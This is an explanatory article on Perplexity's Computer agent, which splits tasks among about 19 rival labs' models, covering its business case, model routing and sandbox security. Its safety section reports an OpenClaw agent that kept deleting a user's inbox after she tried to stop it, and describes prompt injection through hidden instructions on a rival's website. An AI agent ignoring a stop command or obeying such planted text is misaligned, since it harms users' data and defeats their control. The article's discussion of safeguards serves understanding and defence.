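# Perplexity's shift from answer engine to orchestrator of other companies' AI models

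## Perplexity before Computer

Perplexity is a San Francisco software company best known for its answer engine. The engine searches the web and has a language model write a single answer with citations, whereas an ordinary search engine returns a list of links. In February 2026 the company launched Computer, an agent that takes a whole task from a user, splits it into parts and gives each part to one of about 19 AI models. Other companies make most of those models, and several of those companies sell competing agents.

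Four engineers founded Perplexity in 2022. Aravind Srinivas, the chief executive, had been a researcher at OpenAI. Denis Yarats, the chief technology officer, came from Meta's AI research group, Johnny Ho had worked at the question-and-answer site Quora, and Andy Konwinski had helped start the data company Databricks. They first experimented with software that turned plain English into database queries. *Reimagining search* (Yarats and Boaglio, 2024) reports that the founders soon switched to combining a search index with a language model, and that by late 2024 the service was answering more than 250 million queries a month.

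### How an answer engine works

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what text should come next. This training enables it to answer questions, summarise documents and write code. On its own, the model writes only from what it learned in training, so it can't cover events after that training or point to sources for its answers. An answer engine addresses both problems by running a search before the model writes.

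Suppose someone planning a birthday party types, "Which restaurants near York have a private room for thirty people on a Sunday?" That is long for an ordinary search query, but Yarats put the average on Perplexity at around ten words. A model first interprets the question, and the system then runs one or more searches. Google's *Expanding AI Overviews and introducing AI Mode*, which introduced a rival product, calls this step "query fan-out", meaning that the system sends several related searches at once and merges the results. For the birthday party, one search might look for private rooms and another for Sunday opening hours.

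The search returns short passages, or snippets. Perplexity executives told VentureBeat that they had built their index for use by models rather than people. It supplies snippets that fit into a model's context window, the text a model can take in at one time. The executives also said that Perplexity no longer depends on Google or Bing for its index. A model receives the question and the snippets and writes an answer from them, and the system adds citations so that the reader can check the source pages. Perplexity then compares the snippets the search returned with those the model used, and adjusts later searches on similar topics.

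A link to an article in a Perplexity answer does not prove that the system read the article. One executive told VentureBeat that Perplexity may pick up an article's content from a summary elsewhere and still tries to cite the original. Models also sometimes assert things that no source supports.

The writing step matters most for what came later, because the company that runs the search does not have to make the model that writes the answer. Perplexity trained some models of its own, but according to its help pages, users can also choose others, including OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude. Coursera, the online-course company, listed GPT-5, Claude 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4 alongside Perplexity's in-house model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are frontier labs, companies that train the most capable general models, and Perplexity was their customer. Its product was model-agnostic,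 meaning a subscriber could switch from one company's model to another's and keep the same search.

### From an answer to a finished job

The birthday query ends with a list of restaurants, but somebody still has to write to them. An agent is a model run in a loop with tools so that it can carry out a task over many steps, each depending on the result of the last. It could email five restaurants, read the replies, find that two want a deposit, and update a spreadsheet. The programmer Simon Willison has complained that people use the word "agent" as if everyone shared their private definition of it. In *Building effective agents*, he makes an exception for Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang of Anthropic, who reserve the word for systems in which models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". They call a system a workflow if a programmer has set the sequence of steps in advance.

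A model produces only text, so it cannot send an email by itself. The software around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into actions. For the birthday, the harness would give the model a mailbox, a web browser, the guest list as a file and a record of what it did yesterday. It would also contain rules for when to continue and when to stop, including one to ask the user before paying any deposit.

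If the job grows to include train times for the cousins, an illustrated invitation and a seating plan, one model can act as orchestrator, planning the whole job, splitting it and assigning the parts. AI Hero, a site for developers, quotes the Anthropic engineers' description of a "central LLM" (large language model) that breaks down tasks and delegates them to workers. A worker that is itself an agent is called a sub-agent. For example, one sub-agent could correspond with the restaurants while another compares trains.

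Routing means choosing which model handles each part of a task. For an event, the invitation needs a model that can draw. A cheap, fast model can sort the replies into yes and no, while a stronger one may be worth its price for a seating plan that has to keep certain guests apart. Perplexity subscribers who picked Claude from the menu for a search were routing by hand.

### The labs add search, and Perplexity adds a browser

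Perplexity soon had competition in cited search. On 31 October 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT search* (2024) announced that ChatGPT would search the web and link to its sources. Paying users had it that day, and by 5 February 2025 anyone could use it without signing up. OpenAI relied partly on outside search providers, so it did not first need to build an index like Perplexity's. In March 2025 Google began testing AI Mode, which answers a query in prose with web links. Google's shorter AI Overviews, shown within ordinary search results, already had more than a billion users.

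Anthropic followed later, giving Claude a search tool on 20 March 2025. Willison (2025), in *Claude can now search the web*, called the feature "sorely needed" because ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok already had one. At first it was for paying users in the United States, but according to an update to Anthropic's *Claude can now search the web* (2025), it was available on every Claude plan worldwide from 27 May. The companies that supplied Perplexity with models were now offering its main product as a feature of their own.

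Asplund (2026), in *Perplexity Computer vs Claude Cowork*, an analysis for the research firm Sacra, sees this as a pattern in which Perplexity is early with a product and the labs typically erode its advantage within six to twelve months. Its lead in search with citations lasted somewhat longer, since Asplund dates Perplexity's version to 2022 and ChatGPT search arrived about two years later. But the labs had far larger audiences.

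In November 2024, Yarats was already talking about a version of Perplexity to which people could "give tasks and actions". The company took a large step toward this on 9 July 2025 with Comet, a web browser built on the same open-source base as Google's Chrome. Comet used Perplexity as its default search engine and had an assistant in a sidebar. The assistant could send an email, look up directions or buy a product for the user, according to Engadget's *Perplexity's Comet AI browser is available now for $200 per month* (2025). In the terms above, the browser was the agent's harness.

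Comet had to compete with Chrome, which had more than 3 billion users, about 68% of the total. In *AI startups believe Google’s Chrome is vulnerable to a new wave* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025), Ari Paparo, a former Google product director, asked what a newcomer's browser could do "10 times better" than Google's. Perplexity at first offered Comet only to subscribers to its $200-a-month Max plan and some people invited from a waiting list. On 2 October, it made the browser free for everyone (PPC Land, 2025). Perplexity executives later claimed that use of their browser agent was three to five times the figures that the news site The Information had published for ChatGPT's agent. This is weak evidence of a lead because it compares a company's own count with a press report about a rival, but it does suggest why Perplexity thought agents were worth more effort.

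### The retreat from advertising

Free search services usually make money from advertising, and Perplexity tried it early. In November 2024 it began placing sponsored material beside its answers, with the job site Indeed and the grocer Whole Foods among the first advertisers. Six months later, the media buyers interviewed for Digiday's *Perplexity has offered ads for half a year* were interested but mostly unwilling to spend. One analyst in the article called Perplexity "a small fish in a big AI pond". It had around 22 million active users, compared with about 400 million for ChatGPT.

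The head of advertising left within nine months of joining. In October 2025 the company stopped taking new advertisers, and in February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Perplexity had phased out ads and had no plans to bring them back. According to Goodwin, in *Perplexity stops testing advertising*, executives told the newspaper that users have to believe an answer is the best one possible, and that even a clearly labelled ad can make them doubt it. "The challenge with ads is that a user would just start doubting everything," said one executive, whom Semafor also quoted.

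There is some support for the concern that ads reduce trust. EMARKETER's *Perplexity’s retreat from ads marks a split on AI monetization models* cites an Ipsos survey in which 63% of American adults said that ads in AI search results made them trust the results less. But Perplexity had given a different reason a few months earlier, when it stopped accepting new advertisers in October. Its head of publisher partnerships, Jessica Chan, said that the company did not want to overwhelm users with ads too quickly, according to MediaPost's *Perplexity Stops Accepting New Advertisers*.

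Outside observers mostly attribute the decision to Perplexity's scale. Asplund points to its audience of about 100 million people a month, which was much larger than in 2025 but far smaller than ChatGPT's roughly one billion or Google search's 4 billion. The newsletter cafetechinenglish, in *Perplexity wanted to make Google obsolete. What now?*, also cites high prices and uncertain returns for advertisers. Jesse Dwyer, Perplexity's head of communication, said in Digiday's *When it comes to Perplexity’s ad business* that ads brought in less than 0.01% of the company's nine-figure revenue, or under $100,000. Dwyer presented this as restraint, since Perplexity had accepted fewer than 0.5% of the advertisers who asked.

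Both explanations could be true. Perplexity earned almost nothing from ads, so it gave up very little by saying that they damage trust, and it may also have believed this. It now had to rely mainly on subscriptions and sales to businesses, while people could get cited answers from ChatGPT for free, so it needed something else that they would pay for every month.

### A quiet winter and a launch

By the start of 2026 that something looked likely to be an agent, and other people's agents were getting the attention. Programmers were handing long coding jobs to Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. OpenClaw, which the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published under another name in November 2025, drew wider interest. It is a free, open-source harness that runs on the user's own computer, takes instructions through messaging apps such as Telegram or Signal, and works with a model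 from whichever maker the user prefers. By early March about 247,000 people had starred it on GitHub, the site where programmers share code. OpenAI hired Steinberger in mid-February.

OpenClaw was both powerful and risky because users gave it access to nearly everything they had, including email, files and passwords. In the week of Computer's launch, Summer Yue, a security researcher at Meta, posted screenshots that showed her trying to stop OpenClaw from deleting her entire inbox. It kept going, and she had to run to the machine that hosted it. Setup was also difficult, because users had to work in a terminal and arrange their own access keys for the models.

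Goldman (2026), in *After months of quiet, Perplexity’s CEO steps into the OpenClaw moment*, recalls that Srinivas, usually one of the more talkative executives in AI, had gone so quiet that some people wondered whether Perplexity had lost its way. Srinivas said they had been busy building. Dmitry Shevelenko, the chief business officer, said in Jones (2026), *Perplexity’s ‘Computer’ wasn’t always planned*, that the company had not planned the product until frontier models improved sharply in December. Computer took two months to build, compared with six for Comet. Engineers worked in Claude Code, a competitor's agent, for the first month, and staff then used Computer itself to finish the job, including animating its logo.

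Perplexity launched Computer on Wednesday 25 February 2026. It runs in the cloud, so users need no spare machine and can give it work from a phone, the Perplexity app or Slack, the workplace chat service. Srinivas presented it as a single system that unified everything AI could currently do. As with Comet, Max subscribers, who pay $200 a month, got it first. Perplexity promised that business customers and subscribers on the $20 Pro plan would get it in the following weeks.

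## Srinivas's argument for one system over many models

Perplexity spread its reasons for building Computer across Srinivas's posts on X, a company blog post, a press briefing and an interview with Fortune. Together they form an argument with four premises and a conclusion.

1. AI models have become so capable that the products built around them now hold them back.
2. Models are specialising, which means they are growing better at different things.
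3. A whole workflow, from the first request to the finished job, needs several of those strengths.
4. A company that is tied to no single model is best placed to supply them all.

Therefore one system should unify the models, and that system is the valuable product, rather than any model inside it.

Srinivas's argument contains three separate claims: that a model needs a good harness, that a job needs more than one model, and that an independent company should combine the models. A programmer who spends all day in Claude Code clearly believes in harnesses but may not accept the other two claims. An office that pays for both Claude and Gemini believes in using several models but may see no need for another company to combine them.

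### His own words and other people's

Srinivas's quoted remarks mostly state his conclusion. "The orchestration is the product. The model is a tool," he told Goldman. His launch-day posts on X appear in Padmanabhan (2026), *Aravind Srinivas unveils ‘Perplexity Computer’, an AI system that runs projects end-to-end*. In one, he wrote that when models specialise "they just become tools", and compared them to a file system, a browser and search. People rarely choose a laptop for its file system, because they expect it to have one that works and are paying for the whole machine. In another post, he wrote that once AI can operate files, programs and a browser together, it "essentially becomes the Computer".

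The comparison is a little awkward because a model in Computer determines what to do next, which a file system doesn't do. At launch the orchestrator was Claude Opus 4.6, so a competitor's model was directing the other tools. Srinivas's slogan makes most sense if "orchestration" covers the whole arrangement, including the harness and the choice of models, not just the planning.

The idea that products hold models back reached the public mostly in reporters' words. Padmanabhan, writing for Business Today, attributed to Srinivas the view that models were becoming more capable but "harder to deploy effectively on their own". This is a paraphrase, and the claim does not appear in any of the posts the article quotes. Chowdhry (2026), in *Perplexity Launches Computer*, wrote that the products around the models had "increasingly become a bottleneck", without quoting anyone. Chowdhry's version is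 clearer because it locates the problem in the products rather than the models.

In his post about tools, Srinivas assumes that models are specialising. An unnamed senior executive said so at the press briefing, according to VentureBeat: models "are not commoditizing. They're specializing". Models would be commoditising if they were becoming so alike that buyers chose on price. The company's blog post argued that because each frontier model is good at different work, "a full workflow must have access to them all". "All" is too strong, since a job that consists of research and a spreadsheet has no use for a video model, but the argument only requires that a workflow need several models.

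### The comparison with a team

Srinivas explained the need for several models by comparing them with employees. He told Goldman that nobody builds a team in which everyone has the same skills. People look for "diverse strengths", and Perplexity was applying the same logic to AI.

The comparison works less well when one model is the best at everything. A director who is also the company's best accountant still benefits from hiring someone worse at both jobs, because the director's time is limited. A model isn't limited in the same way, because its maker can run many copies at once. The limits are mostly price and speed. Computer originally used xAI's Grok for light tasks because it was fast. Specialisation is one reason to mix models, since another model may do the work better, but even without it, another model may do the work well enough in less time or for less money.

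At the press briefing, executives made a similar comparison between departments, saying that a marketing team would generally do worse with Claude than with Gemini, and an engineering team worse with Gemini than with Claude. Even if this is right, an employer could buy both and let each department use the one it prefers. Srinivas said that more than half of Perplexity's business users were already choosing several models in a single working day. To show that one system should combine the models, Perplexity needs examples of a single task passing between them.

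Dmitry Shevelenko, the chief business officer, gave an example in May on the Big Technology Podcast, transcribed in StationLM's *AI Agents* (2026). He uses Computer to make short podcasts for his children. Claude Opus plans the job, a GPT model writes the script, Grok does quick research, Gemini produces the audio, and Claude Sonnet writes the code that joins the clips. Shevelenko counted four models, though his list has five, from four companies. The example shows one job whose parts call for quite different abilities. It doesn't show that the mixture was better, because he didn't compare the result with a podcast made using one company's models.

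### A better harness, with any number of models

If products are holding models back, that is a reason to build a better harness, whether that harness uses one model or many. Even if Claude were the only model in the world, it would need a harness to organise a birthday party, and a clumsy one would waste its abilities.

There is good support for the need itself. Shevelenko said Computer became possible because models gained the ability, late in 2025, to keep working through long tasks. In his view, they have since been able to do more than people use them for. He called this a "capabilities overhang" and said many people still use AI to look up sports scores and the weather. Part of the problem is the empty box where users type their requests, which he said many find "terrifying". Perplexity was therefore launching 36 ready-made workflows that week, including one that checks every claim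 in a document, though such help would be worth offering even with a single model.

OpenAI has reached much the same view of harnesses. In July 2026 The Deep View reported that a single harness, which it called the company's "secret sauce", now ran both ChatGPT Work and Codex, which had 10 million monthly users. OpenAI makes some of the strongest models in the world and still found it needed to put serious work into the software around them. This is better evidence for Srinivas's starting point than anything Perplexity offered at its own launch, but OpenAI built its harness around its own models.

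Perplexity's best reply, made in its launch blog post, is that as models grow more powerful, "multi-model orchestration makes a versatile AI harness the most powerful one". A harness that can choose among many good models should beat an equally good harness that has only one. This is reasonable if the models differ enough for the choice to matter. The reply therefore depends on models being specialised, and Perplexity's main evidence for that is how its business customers spread their use across models.

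### Several models, or several companies' models?

If models are specialising and jobs involve different kinds of work, it makes sense to use several models, but they could all come from one company. At launch Computer used Gemini for research, Nano Banana for images and Veo for video. Google makes all three and could pass a job among them without Perplexity's help. Specialisation is easiest to see when one model can produce images and another can't, and a large lab can fill that gap with its own models.

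A job needs outside models only if the lab's own models do some part of it noticeably worse than other labs' models. Perplexity's executives think this happens often. At the briefing, one of them praised Claude Opus 4.6 for coding but called it "a terrible writer". On that view, an Anthropic customer who wants an app and a brochure to advertise it should use another lab's model to write the brochure.

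It is harder to say how much worse the lab's own model would be. Shevelenko said on the podcast that the gap between the best model and the second best had never been more than 10 or 15%. He admitted that a single model twice as good as its nearest rival would be "a bad scenario for perplexity". He meant the small gap as reassurance that no lab was coming to dominate the market, but it also limits what customers lose by staying with one lab. Someone who likes Claude may well put up with prose that is 10% worse. Shevelenko's answer was that "best" means little until one asks "best model at what". The gap on a particular task could be much wider than the overall gap.

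Perplexity has another argument for keeping many suppliers, which would hold even if models were not specialising. Shevelenko said that nobody should want to be tied into one model if another will be better three weeks later. In February the company's executives were recommending Gemini for marketing work, and in May he was giving his scripts to GPT because it was "a good writer". Even a customer who used one model at a time would gain from being able to switch. This is a sound reason to let customers choose between models, but Perplexity's answer engine already did so, and that choice doesn't require an agent that divides up the work.

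### Why an independent company?

Even if a job needs models from several companies, someone other than Perplexity could combine them. Users can do some of this themselves with OpenClaw, and a lab could add its rivals' models to its own agent.

Shevelenko replies that the labs won't. He said Codex will never run Gemini and Anthropic won't offer GPT models, whereas Perplexity has no reason to prefer a model just because it trained it. Asplund similarly describes Perplexity as betting that jobs needing a lot of orchestration favour a model-agnostic company over labs that make both the model and the product.

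Shevelenko's "never" is a prediction about what the labs will choose to sell, since no technical barrier stops them from offering rivals' models. The harness under Codex is open source, so outsiders can in principle adapt it to other models. Google has offered a rival's models in its coding tool, Antigravity, though it may have stopped. Users in the Google developer forum thread *Will Antigravity get Opus 4.8?* reported that every Anthropic model had disappeared from their accounts. Another thread, *Frustration with Antigravity model integration (Claude)*, opens with a complaint that the newer Claude models were missing and the catalogue was falling behind. These are angry posts by customers, one of whom pointed out that Claude was still listed on the product's page, and they don't establish whether Google or Anthropic made the decision. Shevelenko's prediction looks good if it was Google,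 but if it was Anthropic, Perplexity has more reason to worry because it also buys from Anthropic, although Srinivas has said he isn't worried about losing access.

Independence also means that Perplexity can't change most of the models it relies on. Latent Space (2026), a newsletter for AI engineers, reported one developer's argument that the best products need a "symbiosis" between model, harness and product. When OpenAI finds that its model keeps mishandling a tool in Codex, it can retrain the model, while Perplexity has to work around the fault or use a different model. Shevelenko acknowledged part of this when he said that Perplexity can train open models further than closed ones.

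The labs also hear about new abilities first. In *How will OpenAI compete?*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans quotes Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of product, as saying that after months of research, a researcher messages her "I have something pretty cool" and asks how she will use it. Evans then cites Steve Jobs's advice to start from the customer's experience and work backwards to the technology. Perplexity would say that it follows this advice. Shevelenko said that building the product is all the company does, and that the labs themselves don't know what a new model will be good at until people use it. He added that the labs give Perplexity early access and ask it to run tests, which would narrow the labs' head start.

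Perplexity isn't entirely neutral about which models it uses either. It adapts some freely available models and runs them itself, and it pays other companies for the rest, so it could be tempted to choose a model because it is cheap to run. Computer gives users some protection by letting them assign parts of a job to particular models by hand, but most people will use an orchestrator to avoid making those choices.

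### Who gets the money

"The orchestration is the product" could mean only that Perplexity sells orchestration. VentureBeat took it as part of a larger bet that companies building on AI models, rather than the companies that make them, will capture most of the value. The four premises can't establish that larger claim without a fifth, that the model makers cannot or will not build an equally good system. If they do, orchestration may be very useful and still earn Perplexity little, because customers will get it from a lab they already pay.

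VentureBeat offered a parallel from early cloud computing, when companies that built good software on commodity infrastructure often did better than their infrastructure suppliers. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that models are not becoming commodities. Anthropic can charge Perplexity a high price for a job that only Claude does well. Perplexity can bargain if Claude, GPT and Gemini can all do the job, but its customers then have less need of someone to choose between them. When the podcast's host suggested that all models might become good enough, leading to a price war, Shevelenko agreed that this would be good for Perplexity.

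Perplexity could add value by choosing among models without depending on any one supplier if a different model led at each kind of work and a close second was always available. It could then pick the best model for each task and switch to the runner-up if the best one's price rose. Srinivas's remark to Goldman that the model layer is "the most competitive it's ever been" is consistent with this. But the conditions are narrow, because the gaps between models would have to be large enough for customers to notice and small enough for Perplexity to switch.

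Evans judged that OpenAI had no strong, clear competitive lead and no unique technology or product, which leaves room for companies that build on the models. Perplexity does poorly by the same test and has far fewer users. Shopifreaks' *Greg Brockman says the massive value of AI is still ahead* (2026) summarises a Fortune interview in which Brockman, OpenAI's president, rejects the idea that models are a finished utility waiting for others to build appliances. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the objection is serious. Perplexity can't count on models staying the same, as a kettle maker can with electricity, and a new model may do alone what Computer had to arrange among several.

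### The argument in June

In June 2026 Srinivas told the 20VC podcast that the model is "no longer the product". He counted Codex and Claude Code as orchestration systems too. Brockman had written a month earlier that "the model alone is no longer the product", in a post that Latent Space quoted. By leaving out "alone", Srinivas makes the model only a component of the product, whereas Brockman's wording suits a company that sells a model together with everything around it.

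Counting Codex and Claude Code as orchestration systems strengthens the case for harnesses, because their makers could have sold access to their excellent models alone but also built agents around them. It also weakens Perplexity's claim to be special. In February, Srinivas could contrast a company that sold orchestration with companies that sold models. If the labs sell orchestration too, Perplexity still differs in that its system can use models from all of them. That difference is real but much smaller, and customers will pay for it only if models from several makers do their work noticeably better or more cheaply.

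Shevelenko had named two other advantages in May: the accuracy that comes from Perplexity's search index and a product that is easy to use. Either could win customers, but both would be just as useful in a product built on a single model, so they are better reasons to favor Perplexity as a company than to accept Srinivas's argument.

Srinivas put more weight on cost in June at Computex, the technology fair in Taiwan. Outlook Business' *Perplexity CEO outlines multi model AI vision at Taiwan event* (2026) reports that he described a "team of agents" using up to 20 models, with a harness that balances performance against privacy and cost. Cost may be a better argument for independence than skills. OpenAI could one day match Claude's code and Gemini's pictures, but it would still have little reason to tell a customer that a rival's cheaper model was good enough.

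## How Computer divides a task among models

Suppose a coffee subscription company wants to compare its prices, delivery terms and customer reviews with those of eight rivals. It asks Computer for a dashboard, a web page of charts and tables that the sales team can open every Monday. The job requires web research, arithmetic, some design and code. Not long ago, the company would probably have given an analyst a few days to do it.

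### From the request to the dashboard

The user describes the result they want and leaves the steps to Computer. The orchestrator breaks the request into tasks and then into smaller subtasks, such as finding what each rival charges for a kilogram of beans. It also has to decide the order of the subtasks. Sub-agents have to find the prices before they can chart them, but one can build the page with dummy figures while others collect the real ones. Techzine describes this kind of overlap, in which one agent drafts while another gathers data.

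The sub-agents can research the web, write documents, process data or exchange data directly with other companies' software, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity Computer bundles rival AI models into one agentic workflow system*. In a system like this, a sub-agent starts with whatever instructions the orchestrator gives it. If those instructions don't specify whether prices should include delivery, eight sub-agents may return correct prices that can't be compared. A mistake in the plan can spoil every sub-agent's work, so the choice of orchestrator matters more than the choice of any other model.

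Each task runs in its own isolated environment in Perplexity's cloud, called a sandbox, with a file system, a web browser and connections to outside services such as email or Slack. Sub-agents can use the files to share work. One that has found 200 prices can save them in a spreadsheet instead of filling the orchestrator's context window with them, and another can then open the spreadsheet and write the code that draws the chart. Perplexity also sells sandboxes to developers separately, and NeuronFeed reports that files from one step remain available in later steps there too.

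Perplexity has applied similar thinking to search. An agent usually runs one search, reads all the results and then decides on the next. The Perplexity engineer Nikolenko argues in the conference talk *Search as Code* (2026) that this floods the model's context window and scales poorly. The alternative is for the agent to write code that runs the searches. For the coffee company, a sub-agent could write a short program that looks up all eight rivals, discards pages without prices and returns a small table.

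Some of these steps will go wrong. For example, one rival may show its delivery charge only at the checkout, where an ordinary search won't find it. According to Techzine, when Computer runs into a problem, it starts new sub-agents to solve it. One of them could open the shop in a browser, put a bag of beans in the basket and read the charge. Perplexity told VentureBeat that Computer can work quietly for long periods and checks in with the user only when it really needs to. For instance, a rival's trade prices might require a login, and the user would have to decide whether to provide one.

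Computer charges for its work in credits, and because it seldom asked users for input, some early users complained that it had used up their credits before they could step in. In *Perplexity Computer in May 2026*, a product manager's guide, Zieminski (2026) welcomes a remedy called plan previews. Computer now drafts a plan and waits for approval before starting a job that will use a lot of credits. The same updates let users see line by line what Computer has changed in a file. Users can also publish a finished site at a web address that Perplexity provides, so the coffee company could put its dashboard online without arranging hosting. Computer can also run on a schedule, as Dotson notes in *Perplexity launches secure sandbox to make its AI agents secure and powerful* (2026), so it could check the rivals' prices again every Sunday night.

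### Which model gets which part

VentureBeat, Techzine and TechSpot all named the same six of the 19 models that Computer used at launch. The last column below gives each model a hypothetical task for the coffee company.

| Work | Model at launch | Maker | Possible part in the dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning, assigning work and coding | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | Split up the request and write the page |
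| Deep research | Gemini | Google | Look into each rival's business |
| Images | Nano Banana | Google | Draw a picture for the top of the page |
| Video | Veo 3.1 | Google | None, unless the sales team wants a clip |
| Quick, light tasks | Grok | xAI | Sort reviews into good and bad |
| Long-context recall and wide search | GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | Find complaints about delivery in hundreds of pages of reviews |

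"Long-context recall" means finding a detail somewhere in a very long text. The division may be less neat than it looks in the table, since Techzine adds that Gemini was also used to create sub-agents, which sounds like the orchestrator's job. Thirteen models remain unnamed. Some are probably Chinese open-weight models, because executives told VentureBeat that Computer's system includes these and that Perplexity runs them in its own American data centres.

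Perplexity doesn't appear to have published the rule by which Computer assigns subtasks. Techzine reports that it automatically picks the best model for each one, which could happen in two ways. Perplexity may have written a fixed table like the one above into the harness, so that every picture goes to Nano Banana. The "best" model would then be the one Perplexity's staff preferred when they last updated the table. Or the orchestrator, Claude, may choose the model it expects to do well in each case, sending a rough sketch to one and a detailed map to another, though it could misjudge how well rival models would do. Either system could also take price into account, and customers would want to know whether it does.

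Perplexity has a commercial reason to keep the rule private. If orchestration is the product, as Srinivas says, the rule is what competitors would most like to copy. But secrecy makes his argument harder to test, because when the coffee company gets a good dashboard, it can't tell whether Computer chose its models well or whether any strong model would have built one as good.

Users who distrust the automatic choice can still assign subtasks by hand. Techzine notes that a user on a budget may want to save an expensive model for the parts that need it. The coffee company might pay for a strong model to write the code and use a cheaper one to sort the reviews. Zieminski likes this option because beginners have fewer decisions to make while experienced users keep control. She prefers to save Opus for hard reasoning.

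Computer's subscribers can also use Model Council, which puts the same question to several models at once, instead of dividing a task among them, and shows their answers together. If the coffee company asked whether to match a rival's price cut, two models might answer yes and a third no, and the owner could compare their reasons. *Latest Perplexity Updates (May 2026)* (2026), a list of new features on the tax website TaxHeal, says that this gives more accurate answers. Seeing several answers shows where the models disagree, though all of them could still be wrong. In an ordinary Computer task, only one model does each part, so the user may never find out that another would have disagreed. In May, according to Zieminski, only Max subscribers could use Model Council.

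### A new orchestrator in ten weeks

By late April Perplexity had replaced Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.7 as the orchestrator, and it then switched to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It announced the second change on 24 April, in a post on X that the website traeai reproduces. Zieminski dates the switch to GPT-5.5 to 4 May, when it appeared in the company's list of changes. Both dates may be right, since the April post said the new default was still rolling out.

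The most important job in Computer had moved from one lab's model to another's without users having to do anything, as a model-agnostic product is supposed to allow. A company that had built its agent on Claude alone would have needed to persuade its customers to switch products.

But the change also caused a problem that customers of a single lab face only when that lab upgrades its own models. A reader who commented on Zieminski's guide pointed out that people build a workflow around one model's quirks, and when the default changes, a prompt that used to work stops working without warning. The reader wrote that this was "brutal" for people who aren't programmers because "nothing tells you the brain changed", and advised pinning the model, which means choosing it manually so that it stays the same. Pinning gives steadier results, but the user no longer benefits when Perplexity finds a better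 orchestrator.

OpenAI's models took on other jobs as well. GPT Image 2 became the default for making and editing images in May, and TaxHeal lists a coding sub-agent that used GPT-5.3 Codex. By the middle of that month, OpenAI's models could plan the coffee company's dashboard, write its code and draw its pictures. Google's Gemini might still do the research, but OpenAI's models could do most of the work. A given job may use only a few of the roster's models, which number about 20, and those may come from only a few companies.

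In July, Dotson still gave the total as "over 19", although several of the names had changed. A complete list of the current models is hard to find. Perplexity has since added an orchestrator built on GLM, an open-weight Chinese model, and by November it was using Claude Opus 5.5 as the default for its newest agents. This returned Anthropic's models to the leading role in at least part of the product, about six months after they had lost it.

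### Whether the cloud is safer

Perplexity presented the sandbox as an advantage over OpenClaw. According to VentureBeat, the company compared OpenClaw's kind of local access to malware because such access can easily damage data or expose private information. Computer didn't need full control of a personal device, as Goldman noted. If a sub-agent wrote a faulty program for the coffee company, any damage would occur in a remote sandbox, and Perplexity said it couldn't spread to the user's device or network.

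This is a good argument about the user's machine, but an agent can also do harm through the accounts it can reach. Summer Yue, the Meta researcher who ran to stop OpenClaw from deleting her inbox, could have had the same trouble with an agent in the cloud. Most people's email sits on their provider's servers, and any agent with permission to manage it can delete it from anywhere. Yue needed an agent that asked before deleting things, or at least stopped when she told it to, and running it in the cloud wouldn't ensure either.

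A sandbox also can't remove the danger of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read. IBM compares it to giving a new employee a folder of research that includes a page with instructions to wire money to a stranger. A rival coffee seller could put invisible text on its website with instructions for visiting agents to send over their clients' price lists. The sandbox would keep these instructions away from the owner's laptop, but the agent may already have the price list and a browser to send it from.

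Developers can reduce the risk by letting an agent use only tools that someone has checked, an approach that IBM also describes. TechSpot reports that Computer's connections to outside tools are "verified". Checking tools protects against malicious ones, but Computer also reads ordinary web pages, and nobody can check all of those in advance. For a competitor analysis, it reads mostly pages written by people who would like the analysis to fail.

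Perplexity strengthened the sandbox in July with SPACE, short for Sandboxed Platform for Agentic Code Execution. The sandboxes it had sold to developers ran in Kubernetes pods, isolated groups of programs that usually share the core of one operating system. SPACE uses Firecracker, open-source software from Amazon's cloud business, to give each task a microVM, a small simulated computer with its own operating system. A program that escapes its pod may reach others on the same system. With a microVM, it has to break out of the simulated computer first.

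Dotson reports that Perplexity tried other firms' sandboxes before building its own. Many isolated the agent well but left passwords and keys exposed, while others suited short jobs but became unreliable when a session ran for days. SPACE can pause a session and resume it later, so the coffee company's job could wait overnight for the owner's answer. It can also branch a session into several sandboxes, so two sub-agents could try different page layouts with the same data.

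According to Zieminski's *What Is Perplexity SPACE?* (2026), SPACE also takes regular snapshots of a session and controls passwords from outside the sandbox. Zieminski adds that Perplexity says all Computer sessions now run on SPACE. Controlling passwords from outside helps protect against prompt injection, because a hidden instruction can't make an agent give away a password it never holds, although the agent could still misuse an account the user has connected.

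In October Perplexity made SPACE, the sandbox that confines its agents, open source, as Albergotti reported in *Perplexity to give away its AI security software* (2026). Other developers can now use it and look for faults in it, which is better than relying on the company's assurance that it keeps agents contained. The rule that picks the agents' models apparently remained private.

### Back to the user's machine

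Despite its warnings about local access, Perplexity announced Personal Computer in March, only weeks after launching Computer. According to NeuronFeed, this version ran on a dedicated Mac mini that stayed on day and night and connected the user's apps and files to Perplexity's servers. OpenClaw's users typically bought a Mac mini for the same purpose, and not needing one had been a selling point of Computer at its launch. As safeguards, Personal Computer asked for approval before sensitive actions and kept a full record of what it had done. On 16 April, Perplexity began bringing it to people's everyday Macs.

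In February Perplexity had argued that local access was an unnecessary risk, but by March it was arguing in effect that approvals and records made the risk acceptable. The models still ran mainly in the cloud, as Voorhees explains in *Perplexity Introduces ‘Hybrid Compute’ for Computer Agent on Apple Silicon Macs* (2026). This does little to resolve the contradiction, because an agent with permission to edit a file can ruin it wherever its model runs.

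It had a practical reason to change its mind. The coffee company's own costs are probably in a spreadsheet on the owner's laptop, and the dashboard can't compare profit margins without them. The owner could upload the file, but uploading would be tedious for a company with thousands of documents, and some might be too confidential to upload.

In the autumn, confidentiality became Perplexity's main argument for running work locally. On 1 September it launched hybrid compute, which lets Computer begin a task in the cloud and hand the confidential parts to a smaller open-weight model on the user's Mac. *Your files stay put* (Nuñez, 2026) reports that the task doesn't have to restart and that the confidential data never leaves the Mac. Perplexity says no agent had done this before. Jon Staff, who leads its Mac and iPhone engineering, told Nuñez that confidential work is often "the most important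 to get right".

For the coffee company, a model on the laptop could read the contracts with its growers and work out the cost of each bag, while models in the cloud compared the rivals. This protects the contracts only if Computer identifies them as confidential. Even then, if the local model sends the cost of every bag to a cloud model for the dashboard, it discloses the figures that a competitor would most like to see, although the contracts themselves stay private.

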